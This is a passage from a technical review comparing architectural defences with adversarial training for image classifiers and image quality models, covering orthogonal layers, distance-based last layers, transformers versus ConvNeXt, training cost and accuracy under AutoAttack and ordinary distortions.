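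Rescaling the arrows to length 1 could be one source of masking. Suppose an arrow points along (1, 0), its input is (0, s), and nothing else acts on it. One update turns it by 45 degrees if s = 1 and by 84 degrees if s = 10. It cannot turn by more than 90 degrees, so strong inputs have a limited effect, but their gradients also shrink. A small change in s changes the angle about fifty times less at s = 10 than at s = 1. It is unknown whether inputs become that strong in the trained network.

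Saturation can't be the whole explanation, because four-dimensional arrows saturate in the same way. With them, the network's accuracy on unaltered images rose to 92.06%, but its robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues conjecture that two-dimensional arrows are too tightly coupled for an attacker to move them separately. Alternatively, the attack may work on the four-dimensional network but fail on the two-dimensional one.

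The four-dimensional network would be a good source for a transfer attack, because gradient attacks easily fool it and it shares most of the main network's design. It would also be useful to run the full AutoAttack on a version without randomness. Habibi and colleagues trained such a version and report 76.81% accuracy for it, apparently under the same gradient attacks they used on their main network. Their results also need replication. One table lists robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13% for two networks with identical settings, so either the table contains an error or results can vary widely between runs.

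### Orthogonal layers in image quality models

In *Robustness as Architecture*, Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025) studied networks that rate image quality. An attacker tries to raise an image's rating without visibly improving it, for example to win an image-enhancement benchmark. The team inserted one approximately orthogonal convolution near the end of each network, removed 10% of the weights and trained for five more epochs. Orthogonal layers do not magnify changes to their input, but the other layers still can, so the method does not provide a robustness certificate.

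The next table shows how much eight-step PGD raises the rating, summed over budgets from 2/255 to 10/255 (lower is better), and then the rank correlation with human ratings on unaltered images (higher is better).

| Model | Unmodified | Orthogonal layer | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | 1.821 / 0.926 | 1.481 / 0.921 | 1.373 / 0.855 |
| KonCept | 1.190 / 0.915 | 0.534 / 0.884 | 0.078 / 0.815 |
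| TReS | 1.086 / 0.918 | 1.084 / 0.919 | 1.085 / 0.886 |

Adversarial training gave more protection on two models, by a wide margin on KonCept, and neither method helped TReS. The orthogonal layer's main advantage was that it preserved agreement with human ratings much better. Meleshin and colleagues emphasise one-step PGD, under which the orthogonal layer beat adversarial training on two of the three models, but not on KonCept. They did not use AutoAttack or an attack adapted to the new layer. Because these models output a rating instead of a class, the results cannot be expressed as robust accuracy.

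### Classifying by distance

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, changed only the last layer. An ordinary last layer multiplies the features by a weight vector for each class, while Wang's simplest version picks the class whose centre is nearest to the features. In a standard-trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, this version stayed accurate under small l∞ perturbations that made the ordinary layer's accuracy collapse.

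The new rule cannot be more robust in itself, because

−‖z − wᵢ‖² = 2z·wᵢ − ‖wᵢ‖² − ‖z‖².

The last term is the same for every class, so the class with the nearest centre also has the highest score in an ordinary linear layer with weights 2wᵢ and biases −‖wᵢ‖². Given the same features, the two layers therefore have the same adversarial examples. The difference in measured robustness must come from the features that training produces or from an attack that works less well on distances. Wang's argument is based on the relative change in a single class's score, but the prediction depends on the differences between scores.

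Wang's full method mixes fixed class centres with centres computed from the current batch, and adds them to networks that are already adversarially trained. Wang recognises that the method masks gradients and attacks it through several substitute networks, including the original network. Most of the other designs described here were tested less carefully.

### Results by norm and budget

The table collects the main results in per cent. The NERO-Net figures are shares of all test images.

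| Data and budget | Network | Training | No attack | Under test | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | standard | 94.78 | 0.00 | AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | k-winners-take-all | standard | 89.3 | 0 | adaptive attack |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | NERO-Net | standard | 93.47 | 0.1 | 20-step PGD |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | Oscillators | no attacks | 86.81 | 70.59 | transferred PGD |
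| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | NERO-Net | adversarial | 84.08 | 34.0 | AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | WRN-94-16 | adversarial | 93.68 | 73.71 | AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | WRN-28-10 | standard | 94.78 | 0.00 | AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | WRN-70-16 | adversarial | 95.54 | 84.97 | AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.42 | LipNeXt | no attacks | 92.7 | 55.8 | certificate |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.14 | LipNeXt | no attacks | 92.7 | 81.7 | certificate |
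| ImageNet, l∞ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | standard | 76.52 | 0.00 | AutoAttack |
| ImageNet, l∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | adversarial | 78.62 | 59.68 | AutoAttack |

Tent networks are missing because nobody has tested them with a comparable attack. LipNeXt's results are lower bounds on robust accuracy, while all the others are upper bounds. Even so, the l2 rows give a rough idea of the gap between certified and adversarially trained networks. The WRN-70-16 keeps 85% accuracy under attack, while LipNeXt guarantees 56% at a slightly smaller budget.

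### Transformers and convolutional networks

*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports 47.60% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet for XCiT-L12, an adversarially trained transformer, while the best ResNet-50 on RobustBench has 34.96%. The two networks also differ in size, age and training recipe, so the gap doesn't by itself show that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks.

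Comparisons within one paper are fairer, because the networks are more likely to have been trained similarly. RobustBench lists several such comparisons from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) and *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). The convolutional networks are all versions of ConvNeXt, a design that borrows ideas from transformers. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at 4/255.

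| Paper | Transformer | Convolutional network | Transformer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Comprehensive Study* | Swin-L, 59.56 | ConvNeXt-L, 58.48 | +1.1 |
| *A Comprehensive Study* | Swin-B, 56.16 | ConvNeXt-B, 55.82 | +0.3 |
| *Revisiting Adversarial Training* | ViT-B, 54.66 | ConvNeXt-B, 56.14 | −1.5 |
| *Revisiting Adversarial Training* | ViT-S, 48.08 | ConvNeXt-T, 49.46 | −1.4 |

The apparent advantage of more than 12 points shrinks to a difference of about one point, and the direction of that difference depends on the type of transformer. The training recipe makes a far larger difference. RobustBench lists four versions of Swin-B, with robust accuracies of 38.30%, 51.56%, 55.90% and 56.16%. It also lists ViT-B at 34.40% and a version with convolutional layers added at the input at 54.66%.

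### Training cost

The strongest argument for using architecture alone is that training takes less compute. Habibi and colleagues estimate that training their network took 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, 358 times fewer than the WRN-94-16. But generating attacks during training accounts for only a factor of about nine. The remaining factor of 40 comes from the WRN-94-16's size and its 300 million images, and adversarial training doesn't require either.

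Adversarial training can also take much less computation than the leading models use. RobustBench includes a small residual network from *Fast is better than free* (2020), which used a one-step attack and so needed only about twice the computation of standard training. Its robust accuracy is 43.21%. Except for the oscillator network, whose true figure is uncertain, no standard-trained network described here comes close to that at the same perturbation budget.

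A new architecture can also add computing time. In Meleshin and colleagues' timings, made before they removed any weights, a training epoch took 101 seconds for the unmodified network, 182 with the orthogonal layer and 184 with adversarial training. The orthogonal layer increased the time needed to rate the test pictures from 32 to 90 seconds, while adversarial training left it almost unchanged.

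Changing the training loss may be a better way to save computation. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) penalises large gradients on unaltered images instead of attacking the images during training. RobustBench lists a Swin-L from this paper with 53.82% robust accuracy on ImageNet. The method works much better with smooth activation functions than with ReLU, so the choice of activation function helps to make attacks in training unnecessary, but only when combined with this special loss.

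### Accuracy on unaltered images

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images by more than is clear from individual papers. Bunzel compared RobustBench's networks with standard-trained networks of the same or a similar design. The average drop in accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100 at an l∞ budget of 8/255, and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. Only two networks were more accurate than their standard-trained counterparts, both by less than half a point.

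The best adversarially trained networks lose less accuracy. The WRN-94-16 is only about one point less accurate than RobustBench's standard-trained WRN-28-10, although training on artificial images probably helped. It is seven points more accurate than the oscillator network and one point more accurate than the best LipNeXt, so these alternatives also trade accuracy for robustness. The orthogonal layers in image quality models come closest to avoiding this trade-off, but they offer less protection.

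### Attacks and distortions not seen in training

Adversarial training prepares a network for one kind of change, and people often argue that a robust architecture should protect against others too. The clearest evidence for this comes from NERO-Net. After adversarial training against l∞ attacks, the evolved network kept about 60% accuracy under l2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, which it had not been trained on, compared with 52% for NSGA-Net. The evolved network was also ahead with standard training, but its accuracy under l2 PGD was only about 8%, compared with less than 1% for NSGA-Net.

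Meleshin and colleagues got mixed results when they compared adversarial training with the orthogonal layer. They tested two attacks, one that adds a single noise pattern that raises the ratings of many pictures, and one that slightly bends the picture. Adversarial training protected Linearity better against both attacks, while the orthogonal layer protected KonCept better against both. On TReS, each method was better against one of the attacks.

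Unlike adversarial attacks, ordinary distortions such as blur, noise and bad weather are not chosen to fool the network. Adversarial training can make a network much less accurate on some of them. In an example by Croce and colleagues with 1,000 foggy CIFAR-10 images, a standard-trained network was 74.4% accurate and three adversarially trained ones were between 22.0% and 38.8% accurate. But adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of distortion. RobustBench lists an average accuracy of 73.46% for a standard-trained WRN-28-10 and 82.82% for a WRN-70-16 trained against l∞ attacks with extra data.

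The oscillator network reaches 82.61% on the same kind of test without any attacks in training, and 77.59% on fog. A network trained with AugMix, which mixes several ordinary distortions of each training image, reaches 89.09% without oscillators or adversarial training.
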